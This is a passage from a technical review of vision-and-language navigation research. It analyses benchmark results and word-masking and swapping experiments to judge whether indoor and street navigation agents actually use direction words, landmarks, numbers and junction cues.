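Yang and colleagues added a command to an existing route. In *Navigating the Nuances*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead built a test set of 1,787 short instructions, each requiring one skill. An agent may have to turn, walk towards or past a landmark, enter or leave a room, or use the stairs. A fifth category involves counting, at which every agent did poorly. The table below gives success rates in percent. Seq2Seq is an early R2R agent, and ScaleVLN learned from a very large collection of automatically generated routes. NavGPT4v chooses its steps by prompting GPT-4 with images and was not trained on R2R.

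| Agent | R2R, unseen buildings | Landmarks | Turns | Rooms | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 15.9 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 57.5 | 11.8 |
| Seq2Seq | 21.5 | 22.0 | 75.3 | 53.1 | 25.9 |
| CLIP-ViL | 52.2 | 36.8 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| HAMT | 63.2 | 36.1 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 68.8 |
| ScaleVLN | 81.0 | 29.9 | 72.9 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| NavGPT4v | 41.3 | 62.9 | 92.7 | 56.3 | 13.6 |
| People | – | 89.4 | 95.8 | 89.9 | 94.4 |

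From Seq2Seq to ScaleVLN, success on R2R almost quadrupled, but success with landmarks remained close to that of an agent walking at random. The agents improved with rooms and stairs, and Wang and colleagues note that more than 35% of the instructions in R2R's unseen buildings involve stairs. The random agent's success rate is as high as 30% because each starting point has only a few available paths.

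The agents had trained on instructions of about 29 words, but short length alone probably doesn't explain their trouble with commands like "walk past the red chair". The same agents followed most of the room and stair commands, which are just as short.

These results also suggest that some of the indoor agents' reliance on object words in the masking figures may be reliance on rooms and stairs rather than on chairs and pianos. Zhu and colleagues counted every noun as an object word, including "room" and "hallway".

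Turning scores of 73% to 80% are less impressive in light of a paired test. Wang and colleagues gave each agent both "turn left" and "turn right" from the same starting view and counted only the cases in which it got both right. Every agent trained on R2R scored much lower on this measure. ScaleVLN was 18 percentage points better at right turns than at left ones. The researchers suspect that such agents sometimes prefer a particular view whatever the command, which would get them one of the two turns right without using the direction word.

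NavGPT4v and similar GPT-4 agents did not have this bias. They were far better than the trained agents at finding landmarks but worse on R2R as a whole, where rooms and stairs matter a lot. The prompt describes the orientation of each view in words, which partly explains their good turning scores. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested the GPT-4 agents on a random sample of only about 130 cases.

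### Tests by type of error

A wrong word in an otherwise correct instruction is also a realistic problem, because people misremember buildings. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) added such mistakes to a version of R2R in which the agent moves freely through the building instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. Each mistake replaced a direction word with its opposite, an object with one often found in the same room (a chair became a sofa), or a room with one that is often next door.

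One wrong direction word lowered the success rate of BEVBert, the leading agent on that task at the time, by 18.6% relative to the same instructions without the error. One wrong object lowered it by 8.5%, one wrong room by 6.7%, and one error of each kind in the same instruction by 30.6%.

Taioli and colleagues conclude that agents moving freely depend more on directions than on objects, and suggest that the fixed viewpoints of the original R2R had hidden this dependence. Their test is fairer than masking in one respect, since each of the three errors changes a single word. But it has no control with a random word, and the swaps are not equally severe. "Right" contradicts "left" completely, while someone looking for a sofa beside a table might well stop at a chair beside it.

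The scoring adds to the imbalance because success still means reaching the original goal. A perfectly grounded agent should therefore fail after most direction swaps. The right response to an object swap is less clear. The agent might search for a sofa that is not there, or it might realise from the rest of the instruction that the speaker meant the chair. BEVBert's smaller loss after object swaps could mean that it ignored the object or that it recovered sensibly from the mistake.

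### Navigators built on large models

Most of the agents above were built before it became common to fine-tune a large vision-language model to navigate. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, examined four navigators built this way: CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA. Their reported success rates on the free-moving version of R2R are about 65% for the first three and 54% for NaVILA.

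The method alters random groups of inputs and measures how far the planned movement changes. It can blur parts of an image, delete words or replace them with their opposites. For each altered input, the score is

δ = average over the planned steps of [squared distance between the two positions + λ × difference in heading]

where the two positions are those the agent would reach with the original and the altered input, and λ puts turns and forward steps on a common scale. A word's final score is its average over all the random alterations that included it.

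In the paper's examples for CorrectNav, the high-scoring words include verbs for the current part of the route, such as "stop", and nouns such as "kitchen" and "doors". Makowski and colleagues conclude that the four navigators are sensitive to images, words and memory, and do not depend on any one of them alone. These results are more favourable than those for the outdoor agents, but the score measures any change in movement, whether or not the new movement suits the new input. Deleting "kitchen" could change the plan because the agent was heading for the kitchen or because the sentence no longer made sense.

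They also compared the sensitive parts of the images with regions that people had marked as important at 200 decision points. Of the most sensitive 1% of pixels, 48% (NaVILA) to 66% (CorrectNav) lay inside the marked regions. Of the most sensitive half, only 34% to 40% did. How good these results are depends on how much of each image people marked. If they marked a third, about 33% of randomly chosen pixels would fall inside the marked regions.

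*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies similar tests to robot policies. It edits the instructions given to VLAs in five ways, from changing one word to removing the whole text, to find which layers inside the model respond. One edit replaces an object's name with a more general term, which should leave the task much the same. Another inserts the name of one of 50 objects that appear in no LIBERO scene, which deliberately makes the task impossible. A reaction to this edit shows that the name matters to the model, but it cannot show that the model would have gone to the right object, because there is no correct movement to compare it with.

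### Comparing finished agents

These experiments describe how trained agents behave, but none shows that a grounding intervention caused that behavior, because the agents differ in too many ways. For instance, VLN-Transformer and Recurrent VLN-BERT learned from different instructions in different environments and used different image features. Any of these differences could explain why only one used object words.

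EnvDrop and its CLIP version are a better-matched pair because they share the same structure and differ in how they encode images. Switching to the CLIP version raised the object score from 11.1 to 12.8 and barely changed the turning score. This small gain came from better vision, so it does not show what effect negatives or auxiliary losses would have.

HAMT is the most relevant model here because it was trained with auxiliary losses. One auxiliary task was to predict the next heading directly, and another was to predict the spatial relation between two views. Yang and colleagues suspect that these two tasks helped HAMT turn correctly. If they are right, the auxiliary losses improved its use of direction words but not its use of landmarks. But HAMT's architecture also differs from EnvDrop's, which could have had the same effect, and Yang and colleagues tested only the released version. Settling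 this would require comparing versions of HAMT trained with and without those tasks, using the same commands at the same points.

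## Indoor agents trained to match instructions with paths

Hahn and colleagues retrained VLN-BERT, the path-ranking agent described earlier, with three remedies and compared which words it used before and after each one. The original agent had an unusual deficit, as it used nouns but ignored directions.

### How VLN-BERT learns to score a path

VLN-BERT's training has four stages. First, the language part starts from a model that learned to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books. Second, the model trains on 3.3 million captioned web images to learn what things like stairs and sofas look like. Third, it fills in hidden words and image regions in R2R's pairs of instructions and paths. To complete "turn BLANK", for example, it should have to consult the path. Only the fourth stage teaches it to choose between paths.

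In that stage the model scores four paths for each instruction. One ends within three metres of the goal, and the other three, the negatives, do not. Write s⁺ for the score of the successful path and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the others:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)) ]

If all four scores are equal, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. It approaches zero as the successful path pulls ahead.

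The endpoint alone determines whether a path is a negative and whether it counts as a success. All four paths come from a beam search by EnvDrop, a sequential agent that was trying to follow the instruction. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* reports that EnvDrop's wrong paths often contain meaningful mistakes, which makes them useful for training. But nothing ensures that a negative differs from the correct path in one particular respect, such as turning right at the piano instead of left.

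The model receives the information it would need to use direction words. Each image region comes with its angle relative to the agent's current and next headings, so the input for a piano on the left differs from the input for a piano on the right.

VLN-BERT succeeded on 30.5% of instructions in unseen buildings when trained from scratch and on 59.3% with all the pretraining stages. But this gain is weak evidence of grounding. *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* (2023) reports that navigation models pretrained on routes paired with instructions for other routes did worse than models pretrained on correct pairs, but better than models without pretraining.

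### Airbert and its shuffled negatives

In *Airbert*, Guhur, Tapaswi and colleagues (2021) kept VLN-BERT's architecture but changed its training data and added a new kind of negative example. They collected 1.4 million indoor photographs and 0.7 million captions from Airbnb listings. They imitated routes by stringing together four to seven photographs from one listing, and imitated instructions by taking real ones from R2R and replacing their noun phrases with phrases from the captions.

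One of the resulting instructions begins "exit extra guest room and turn left". The photographs show the guest room, but the left turn comes from the original instruction and corresponds to nothing in them. These examples train the model to match nouns with images, but not turns with movements. This may be one reason Airbert neglects directions, though nobody has tested this.

For every correct pair, Guhur and colleagues created nine negatives by shuffling either the photographs or the captions. The loss has the same form as VLN-BERT's, with nine wrong pairs instead of three. A shuffled pair contains the same objects and words as the correct one, so the model has to check their order as well as whether the bedroom in the instruction appears somewhere on the path. But it can check the order with nouns alone, for example by checking that the bedroom comes before the kitchen. After this pretraining,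 Airbert trains on shuffled R2R pairs and then, like VLN-BERT, on choosing one successful path over three unsuccessful ones.

Guhur and colleagues also compared several additions to VLN-BERT's last training stage:

| Addition | Success in unseen buildings |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Two more unsuccessful paths | 59.1% |
| An extra loss that emphasises keywords | 61.4% |
| Two instructions with plausible wrong keywords | 61.6% |
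| Two shuffled paths | 62.0% |

Adding more negative examples of the kind VLN-BERT was already trained on did not change its scores, while adding new kinds improved them slightly. The scores do not show whether these additions changed which words the model used.

### Nouns without directions

Hahn and colleagues tested two path-ranking agents (VLN-BERT and Airbert) and two sequential ones (Recurrent VLN-BERT and PREVALENT) on R2R's unseen buildings. They masked one class of words at a time, and in a separate test they swapped every "left" and "right". Their "spatial" class has 13 words, including "left", "right", "straight", "through", "up" and "past". The table shows each agent's success rate with intact instructions and the percentage points it lost with each change. A negative number is a gain.

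| | VLN-BERT | Airbert | Recurrent VLN-BERT | PREVALENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, intact instructions | 55.90% | 66.45% | 62.75% | 58.02% |
| Nouns masked | 12.22 | 16.51 | 18.82 | 14.78 |
| Object words masked | 5.50 | 8.98 | 8.12 | 8.64 |
| Spatial words masked | 0.26 | 1.87 | 13.11 | 7.50 |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 0.34 | 0.63 | 8.09 | 6.42 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | −0.17 | 0.42 | 16.05 | 10.15 |

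Success still meant reaching the original goal, so a drop in success after the swap suggests that the agent was using the swapped words. Recurrent VLN-BERT often failed when the instruction told it to turn the wrong way, while the success rates of the two path-ranking agents hardly changed. The sequential agents used both kinds of word, as they did in the masking tests by Zhu and colleagues.

Hahn and colleagues had no random-word control, so these losses don't measure reliance in the strict sense. Nouns make up about 28% of an R2R instruction, while "left" and "right" make up 7%. Comparing object words with spatial words is fairer, because their shares are closer, at about 10% and 13%. VLN-BERT lost 5.5 points without the object words and 0.3 without the spatial words.

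Both path-ranking agents were trained with negatives, and both relied more on landmarks than on direction words. This counts against the idea that training with negatives drives agents to use direction words as an easier substitute for landmarks. However, these agents also differ from the sequential agents in other ways. Hahn and colleagues suspect that seeing a whole path at once allows a model to match nouns with objects along it and disregard the rest of the instruction. A sequential agent cannot look ahead, so phrases like "turn left" are more useful to it.

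They also considered whether the buildings left the agent no other way to turn. Routes averaged 1.67 turns, and at 92.87% of those turns the agent could have gone another way. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but they counted the ways through the building, whereas a path-ranking agent can choose only from its list of candidate paths.

EnvDrop produces the list of candidate paths after reading the instruction, and it relied on direction words in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so many of the candidates may already turn in the instructed direction. The original VLN-BERT set-up makes this list once for each instruction. If Hahn and colleagues reused those lists after swapping "left" and "right", VLN-BERT may often have had no candidate that fitted the new instruction. Even with the entire instruction masked, VLN-BERT chose a successful path 30.23% of the time, about twice the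 rate of an agent walking at random. Counting the lists that contain a path with the opposite turn would show how much of VLN-BERT's apparent neglect of direction words comes from the candidates.

### The scores register directions a little

In a different test of the same two models, Guhur and colleagues kept the path fixed and gave each model 11 versions of the instruction for that path, one correct and ten corrupted. The table shows how often each model scored the correct version highest in unseen buildings. Random guessing would do so 9.1% of the time.

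| Corruption | VLN-BERT | Airbert |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns replaced | 58.7% | 66.6% |
| Nouns swapped within the instruction | 52.3% | 61.1% |
| "Left" and "right" switched | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Both models did far better than chance on directions, which seems to contradict Hahn and colleagues. The two results are compatible if a direction word changes the score only slightly. Suppose the correct path scores 8.0 with "left" and 7.5 with "right", while the next best path scores 5.0. The model will prefer the correct instruction in the test by Guhur and colleagues but choose the same path with either instruction in the test by Hahn and colleagues. Alavi's image classifiers showed a similar gap between changed scores and changed answers.

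The direction scores are probably less impressive than they look. An average R2R instruction contains "left" or "right" only about twice, and switching one or both gives only three different wrong versions. If the ten corrupted instructions included repeats, chance would be closer to 25% than to 9%. The noun scores may also be inflated, because replacing "bedroom" with "sofa" can produce a sentence such as "exit the sofa", which a model could reject without looking at the path.

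There is some evidence that the nouns affect VLN-BERT's scores through the images. When its designers removed "stop next to the fridge" from an instruction, the image region the score was most sensitive to shifted from the fridge to the stairs, which the shortened instruction still mentioned. This is close to what grounding requires, but they showed only three such examples and did not test whether the model would choose a different path if the fridge were elsewhere.

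### Three remedies for VLN-BERT

Hahn and colleagues wanted VLN-BERT to rely less on nouns and more on spatial words. They first tried an idea from Airbert, shuffling the images of the correct path and using the result as an extra negative example in the last training stage. They hoped this would force the model to attend to where things were along the route.

The second was an auxiliary loss. Ordinary training hides a random 15% of the words, so it rarely hides "left" or "right". At the end of the third stage, Hahn and colleagues added ten passes through the data in which they hid every spatial word and nothing else. The model had to fill them in from the remaining words and the path. They tested this loss only together with the shuffled negatives.

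The third remedy was to train on about 6,000 new instructions that named almost no objects. A program chose routes in the training buildings and described them from their coordinates. Turns of more than 30 degrees became "turn left" or "turn right", turns of more than 120 degrees became "turn around", and straight stretches became phrases like "go straight for 3 meters". The third stage of training added these examples to the R2R data, but the last stage, where the model learns to choose between paths, did not use them.

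The next table gives the losses in percentage points for the standard agent and the three retrained versions.

| | Standard | Shuffled negatives | Shuffled negatives and spatial loss | Generated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, intact instructions | 55.90% | 59.00% | 60.62% | 54.53% |
| Nouns masked | 12.22 | 13.24 | 17.28 | 14.26 |
| Object words masked | 5.50 | 6.04 | 8.26 | 7.66 |
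| Verbs masked | 0.13 | 0.04 | 17.28 (probably a misprint) | 0.89 |
| Spatial words masked | 0.26 | 1.74 | 1.62 | 0.46 |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | −0.17 | 2.59 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| Whole instruction masked | 25.67 | 30.01 | 28.73 | 28.82 |
| All images masked | 29.38 | 40.14 | 39.21 | 40.57 |

In the version with both shuffled negatives and the spatial loss, masking verbs and masking nouns gave the same success rate, 43.34%. Masking verbs lowered the success rate of the other three versions by less than a point, and Hahn and colleagues do not discuss the larger drop in this one. The noun figure was probably copied into the wrong row.

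Hahn and colleagues conclude that the first two remedies together encourage the model to use spatial information. The swap supports this, since it now lowers performance by 3.19 points and previously did not lower it at all. But shuffling alone accounts for 2.59 of those points. The loss designed for spatial words added only 0.60, and masking spatial words hurt performance slightly less with that loss than without it.

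The combined remedies did not reduce the reliance on nouns. Masking nouns lowered the success rate by 17.28 points after the remedies, compared with 12.22 before. Relative to each version's success rate, the drop was 21.9% for the standard agent, 22.4% with shuffled negatives and 28.5% with the spatial loss as well. Shuffling therefore barely changed the reliance on nouns, and the increase came with the spatial loss, which was meant to promote the use of spatial words.

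One possible explanation is that nouns help the agent fill in the hidden words. In "go BLANK the stairs" or "walk BLANK the door", the noun rules out most of the 13 candidates, and the images identify the right word among those left. Training on this task could strengthen the link between the word "stairs" and images of stairs without making "up" any more important for choosing a path. Hahn and colleagues did not test this.

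After the interventions, the agents relied slightly more on direction words and also more on nouns, so neither replaced the other. The interventions partly corrected the agents' failure to use words like "left" and "right", which a navigator is supposed to follow.

None of these tests measures grounding, so it could still have improved or stayed the same. The larger loss without images is compatible with a closer connection between words and things, but it appeared in all three retrained versions, including the one with generated instructions, whose use of words hardly changed. The standard agent may simply have been unusually good at guessing without images.

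### Why masking and swapping disagree

After the combined remedies, swapping "left" and "right" lowered the agent's score by 3.19 points, but masking them lowered it by only 0.21. If the agent now needed these words, masking them should have lowered its score much more.

Training with the spatial loss may partly hide how much the model needs spatial words. During those ten extra passes, the model saw only instructions with every spatial word missing, so a masked "left" was already familiar at test time. The model may also have learned to infer the missing word. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version trained with shuffled negatives alone showed the same pattern (2.59 points for the swap and 0.76 for masking).

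A second explanation is that the remedied agent uses direction words only as a weak additional cue. If "left" is missing, the nouns would usually still be enough to identify the best path. Replacing "left" with "right" would lower the correct path's score and might raise another's, which would be enough to change the agent's choice in a few close cases.

Airbert's result casts some doubt on even this small effect. Airbert was also trained with shuffled pairs, both in pretraining and on R2R, but the swap lowered its score by only 0.42 points. Hahn and colleagues used their shuffled paths in the last stage, alongside the unsuccessful candidates, which may explain the difference. If it doesn't, the effect of shuffling on VLN-BERT may have been partly due to chance.

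### How large is the error?

R2R's unseen validation buildings have 783 routes with three instructions each, or 2,349 instructions, so each instruction accounts for 0.043 points. With the swap, the standard VLN-BERT succeeded on four more instructions and Airbert on ten fewer. After the combined remedies, the swap reduced VLN-BERT's successes by 75.

Since the same agent attempted the same routes before and after the swap, the sampling error depends on how many outcomes changed. Let L be the number of instructions on which the agent succeeded only before the swap, G the number on which it succeeded only afterwards, and n the total:

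standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n

Hahn and colleagues report only the net change, L − G = 75. If a tenth of all outcomes changed, L + G would be 235 and the standard error 0.65 points. The three instructions for each route are not independent, which in the worst case multiplies the standard error by √3, to about 1.1 points. The 95% interval around 3.19 would then be about 1.0 to 5.4, so the remedied agent probably does react to swapped directions. But the extra 0.60 points from the spatial loss is only 14 instructions and could easily be noise.

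Attributing the reaction to the remedies is harder, because training the same model twice can give different results. Hahn and colleagues used the same random seeds for every version but report no repeated runs or error bars. Their standard VLN-BERT also scored 3.36 points below the published figure of 59.26%. They attribute this gap to different hardware and drivers, but it is larger than the 3.10-point gain in success rate they got from shuffled negatives.

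Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNav*, trained a navigator three times and tested it on the version of R2R in which the agent moves freely. Success averaged 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. Resampling the 11 unseen buildings gave a 95% interval of 47.1% to 58.8% for that average. Eleven buildings are a small sample, regardless of how many instructions they contain. These figures are for success rates, not swap costs, but they suggest caution about differences of two or three points between single runs.

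Swapping directions lowered the score of the version with generated instructions by only 0.55 points, which leaves little to explain. That version's success rate also fell by 1.37 points in unseen buildings. It rose only in the training buildings, from 66.67% to 68.04%, although Hahn and colleagues write in their conclusion that performance improved with the added data.

They also tried the spatial loss and the generated instructions on Recurrent VLN-BERT. The spatial loss changed success by less than 0.1%, and the generated instructions improved it by about 1.5%. They suggest that this agent had little to gain because it already used all kinds of words.

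### Negatives made by changing the words

VLN-BERT's negative training examples pair an instruction with a wrong path. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, also made negatives by changing the instruction, and trained separate models with different kinds of negatives. Their model scores how well an instruction describes a path and does not navigate. Researchers can use the scores to judge automatically generated instructions.

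A direction swap replaced phrases such as "left", "up" or "into" with alternatives. An entity swap exchanged the names of things, turning "exit the bedroom" into "exit the bathroom". A phrase swap removed, repeated or reordered parts of the instruction. The altered paths included reversed routes, partly random routes, and routes with one viewpoint replaced by a neighbour. Every model also trained on mismatched pairs that combined the instruction from one example with the path from another.

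The measure is AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen good pair above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows how well the model distinguished good instructions from poor ones in unseen buildings, where the instructions were judged by whether people following them reached the goal.

| Added negatives | Direction swaps | Entity swaps | Phrase swaps | Good and poor instructions |
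|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 69.1 |
| Direction swaps | 89.0 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| Entity swaps | 70.3 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Phrase swaps | 70.1 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 70.3 |
| Altered paths | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| All of these | 84.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 73.5 |

A model trained on one kind of changed instruction learned to recognise that kind and almost nothing else. Training on direction swaps raised the direction score by 18 points and left the entity score about the same, and training on entity swaps had the reverse effect. These results show no sign of one cue replacing another. A model trained on every kind did well on all of them, though slightly less well than each specialised model did on its own kind.

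Training on altered paths raised the model's score for recognising paths with a replaced viewpoint from 65.3 to 92.4, but did not make it better at noticing wrong words. This is consistent with the result for Airbert, which neglected directions after training on shuffled paths, and makes the effect of shuffling on VLN-BERT look more surprising.

The high scores may overstate what the specialised models understood. Zhao and colleagues tested them in buildings seen in training, on errors generated by the same procedure as the training negatives. Some of these errors may be recognisable from the text alone, since a random swap can produce an odd sentence. Training on direction swaps raised the score for telling good instructions from poor ones by only one point (last column), which also suggests that the high scores overstate understanding.

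Zhao and colleagues also had people follow the corrupted instructions, which shows how much a competent navigator's success rate drops. With correct instructions, people reached the goal in 75.1% of attempts. Direction swaps lowered this by 16.2 points and entity swaps by 23.8. Recurrent VLN-BERT lost 16.05 points after the left–right swap, similar to the human loss from direction swaps, while VLN-BERT lost only 3.19 even after the combined remedies. The comparison is rough because the human test used longer instructions and changed more kinds of direction word.

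### Newer remedies and tests

Studies of indoor remedies usually target one class of words with a loss and then measure overall navigation. Few report results by word type. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) describes a counterpart to Hahn and colleagues' spatial loss that hides the landmark words during pretraining, so the model has to recover them from the images along the path. The evaluation measures include success rate, path length and distance from the goal, none of which can show whether the agent then uses landmark words more. The choice of hidden words doesn't reliably predict which words the agent will use, since in VLN-BERT hiding the spatial words went with greater reliance on nouns.

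LAW2, a new benchmark from *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026), would suit such comparisons better. It consists of paired instructions for the free-movement version of R2R. The building, starting position and agent settings stay the same within each pair. One kind of edit flips a direction, another leaves only the goal, and a third rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. Each kind of edit has its own expected response, so an agent that follows a flipped direction can get credit for it.

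## Junctions, counts and instruction length as cheap cues

Hahn and colleagues tested how indoor agents respond to different kinds of words. Agents can also use cues those tests did not cover, such as street layout, the numbers in an instruction, or the instruction's length. There is good evidence that street agents use junctions, weak evidence that any agent uses number words, and almost no evidence about length.

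### Junctions

Schumann and Riezler gave their street agent, ORAR, two extra inputs at every step to help it work in parts of Manhattan where it had not trained. One was the change of heading described earlier, which shows when the software has rotated the agent. The other was the number of streets leading out of the current panorama (two, three, four, or more than four). Two means an ordinary stretch of street, and any higher number means a junction.

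The experiments compare versions trained with and without the junction feature, and with different kinds of image input. Low-level features come from an earlier layer of an image-recognition network, and high-level features come from the layer just before the one that classifies the image. Segmentation features record how much of each view belongs to each of 25 classes, such as road, car or vegetation. The table gives task completion in unfamiliar streets, averaged over ten training runs.

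| Image input | map2seq, with junctions | map2seq, without | Touchdown, with junctions | Touchdown, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level features | 30.3% | 7.1% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| High-level features | 24.6% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Segmentation | 31.1% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| None | 30.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 2.8% |

On map2seq, the agent completed about as many routes without images (30.5%) as with low-level image features (30.3%). When it had those image features but no junction feature, it completed only 7.1%.

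An agent can follow the instruction "turn left at the second intersection" without visual input if it knows how many streets lead out of the current panorama. It keeps going forward while there are only two. The first time the number rises to three or more, the agent has reached the first intersection, so it remembers this and continues. The second time, it turns left.

Without the feature, the agent has to spot junctions in the images, and a small error can send it in the wrong direction. The left action rotates the agent to the next available street on its left. In the middle of a block, the only other street is the one behind it, so an agent that turns one panorama too early heads back the way it came.

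The junction feature also lets an agent follow some landmark instructions without seeing the landmark. For example, an agent told to turn left at a church can guess that the church is at the next junction, and it may be right. Map2seq makes such guesses easier because its routes are always the shortest way to the goal, which leaves fewer sensible directions at each intersection.

This agent gets the number of streets at an intersection from the dataset's map, not from the photograph, and the number is the same whether there is a church or a bank on the corner. The 23-point gain on map2seq therefore comes from the structure of the environment and does not show whether the agent can find a church. The agent may still ground the word "intersection" in a narrow sense, since the word affects its action through a real intersection.

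Schumann and Riezler point out that the agent could have worked out the number by rotating until the first view reappeared. This is possible only because the software restricts the agent to headings that face along a street. The feature would not exist for an agent that moves freely. *DaViNCi* (2026), an outdoor dataset with continuous actions and routes of roughly 200 to 800 metres, could be used to test how well agents find junctions by sight.

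Agents can already navigate familiar streets without the junction feature. In the training area, ORAR with high-level features completed 46.7% of map2seq routes with the junction feature and 47.5% without it. It had apparently learned what those particular junctions looked like, but this knowledge did not carry over to new ones.

The map2seq figures bear some resemblance to substitution. Without the junction feature, adding images raised completion from 5.5% to between 7.1% and 12.1%. With the feature, images added at most 0.6 points. The agent gained less from images once it had an easier source of information. However, the images may only have helped it find junctions, in which case it did not give up any use of landmarks. The experiment does show that junctions are a powerful, easily used cue. But the junction feature was not a grounding remedy, so the experiment does not show that agents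 switch to junctions when a remedy discourages them from using another cue.

### Where images still help

Images did help on Touchdown, where low-level features raised completion from 9.5% to 14.9%. A Touchdown agent starts facing a random direction, and the instruction begins by telling it how to orient itself, for example by turning until some scaffolding is on its right. A map2seq agent starts facing the correct direction.

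ORAR's better choice of directions without images, mentioned earlier, is one part of a larger comparison. Schumann and Riezler tested orientation, directions and stopping separately, supplying the correct actions for the other two each time. These are the results for unfamiliar streets:

| Image input | Orientation | Directions | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level features | 84.1% | 52.4% | 35.2% |
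| High-level features | 67.6% | 45.7% | 36.1% |
| None | 60.5% | 57.9% | 34.0% |

Images helped with orientation, made directions worse, and hardly affected stopping. If the three parts were independent, the agent with low-level features would complete 0.841 × 0.524 × 0.352, or 15.5%, of the routes. It completed 14.9%, so this breakdown accounts for its score fairly well, and stopping is the weakest part.

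A further experiment confirms that the images mattered mainly at the start. Schumann and Riezler trained agents on both datasets together and tested them on unfamiliar Touchdown routes. The agent completed 11.7% of the routes without images, 19.3% with low-level image features throughout, and 18.3% with those features for the first action only.

Orientation is therefore where this agent is most likely to use visual grounding. The agent might be looking for the scaffolding, but high-level features, which should be better for recognising objects, helped much less than low-level ones. So it may be using something simpler, such as the general appearance of the street ahead.

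The stopping results are more discouraging. Touchdown instructions often end at a visible landmark. Zhu and colleagues reproduce one that ends just past a wall with a purple zigzag pattern. An agent that recognised such landmarks should stop more accurately with images than without.

ORAR may also have used its step count, which it receives as input, to decide when to stop. Schumann and Riezler describe most routes as about 35 to 45 panoramas long. If the lengths were spread evenly, an agent that always stopped at the 40th panorama would be within one panorama of the goal on 3 routes out of 11, or 27%. The true figure is probably lower because Touchdown also has some shorter routes, but it would still make up a good part of the 34% that ORAR achieved without images. Schumann and Riezler did not test the agent without its step count.

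### Number words

The instruction with the zigzag wall also tells the agent to go straight through three intersections, turn left at the next one, and pass one more. To follow it, the agent has to keep track of the junctions it passes and use the word "three" to decide how many to pass. An agent could keep track of junctions and still ignore the number in the text.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents used number words. They selected about 2,000 RxR instructions and 1,000 Touchdown instructions that contained a number from 1 to 20 or "1st" to "20th". Each instruction had about two number words. They masked or replaced the numbers and ran the usual random-word control. The table gives the change relative to each agent's original score.

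| Agent | Dataset | Original score | Numbers masked | Numbers replaced | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | 36.05% | −4% | −3% | −6% |
| HAMT | RxR | 47.38% | −5% | −6% | −3% |
| RCONCAT | Touchdown | 11.76% | +3% | +1% | −5% |
| ARC | Touchdown | 14.24% | −7% | +2% | −4% |
| VLN-Transformer | Touchdown | 16.31% | −3% | −11% | −6% |

In six of the ten comparisons, changing the numbers did no more harm than masking random words. Reliance on number words, calculated from the masking results, ranges from −8 points for RCONCAT to 3 points for ARC.

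Zhu and colleagues read the results more favourably. They conclude that HAMT and VLN-Transformer, the two Transformer-based agents, can reason about numbers to some extent, because both did worse with a wrong number than with a blank. For HAMT, the difference is one percent of its score. For VLN-Transformer it is eight percent, but that agent succeeded so rarely that this amounts to about 13 routes out of 1,000. This is weak evidence that VLN-Transformer uses numbers, and the abstract's phrase "strong numerical reasoning ability" overstates it.

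The small losses don't prove that agents cannot count, either. Many numbers in these instructions have little to do with the route. An RxR instruction might mention four chairs on the right, and an agent can walk past them without counting. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (2024) reports counts in 36% of 25 manually analyzed Touchdown instructions, whereas about 70% of the Touchdown instructions used by Zhu and colleagues contained a number word. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that many of the number words they changed, perhaps especially "one", were not counts.

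The street agents may also have failed to recognize intersections. None of the three had ORAR's junction feature, and an agent that cannot tell when it has reached an intersection cannot use the word "three" to count them. ORAR could keep track of junctions, but its masking tests covered only object and direction words, not numbers. The skill tests described earlier, in which every agent counted poorly, don't separate recognizing intersections from counting them.

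A better test would give ORAR a route where it could turn left at either the second or the third junction, then change "second" to "third" in the instruction. The test should score where the agent turns, not whether it reaches the original goal. If it still turned at the second junction, it would be using junctions but ignoring the number word.

### Why length might tell an agent when to stop

English RxR instructions average 101 words and RxR routes average about 8 steps, or roughly one step for every 13 words. An agent that used this ratio to decide when to stop would stop after about four steps on a 50-word instruction, whatever the words were.

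An agent should stop when it has carried out the last part of the instruction. One that only tracks how much of the text it has used will normally look the same, because the text runs out at about the time the route does. Ku and colleagues used RxR's recordings to compare people's progress through the instruction, in words, with their progress along the route, in steps, and found that the two stayed closely aligned. The share of text used is therefore a good estimate of the share of the route completed, and an agent trained to predict its own progress could exploit this.

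That alignment is within single instructions. There appears to be no published correlation between instruction length and route length in R2R, RxR or Touchdown. The available averages suggest the correlation may be modest, because instruction length also depends on who wrote the instruction. On almost the same set of RxR routes, instructions by speakers in the United States averaged 129 words, and those by English speakers in India averaged 87. Map2seq and Touchdown routes are similar in length, but Touchdown's instructions are much longer.

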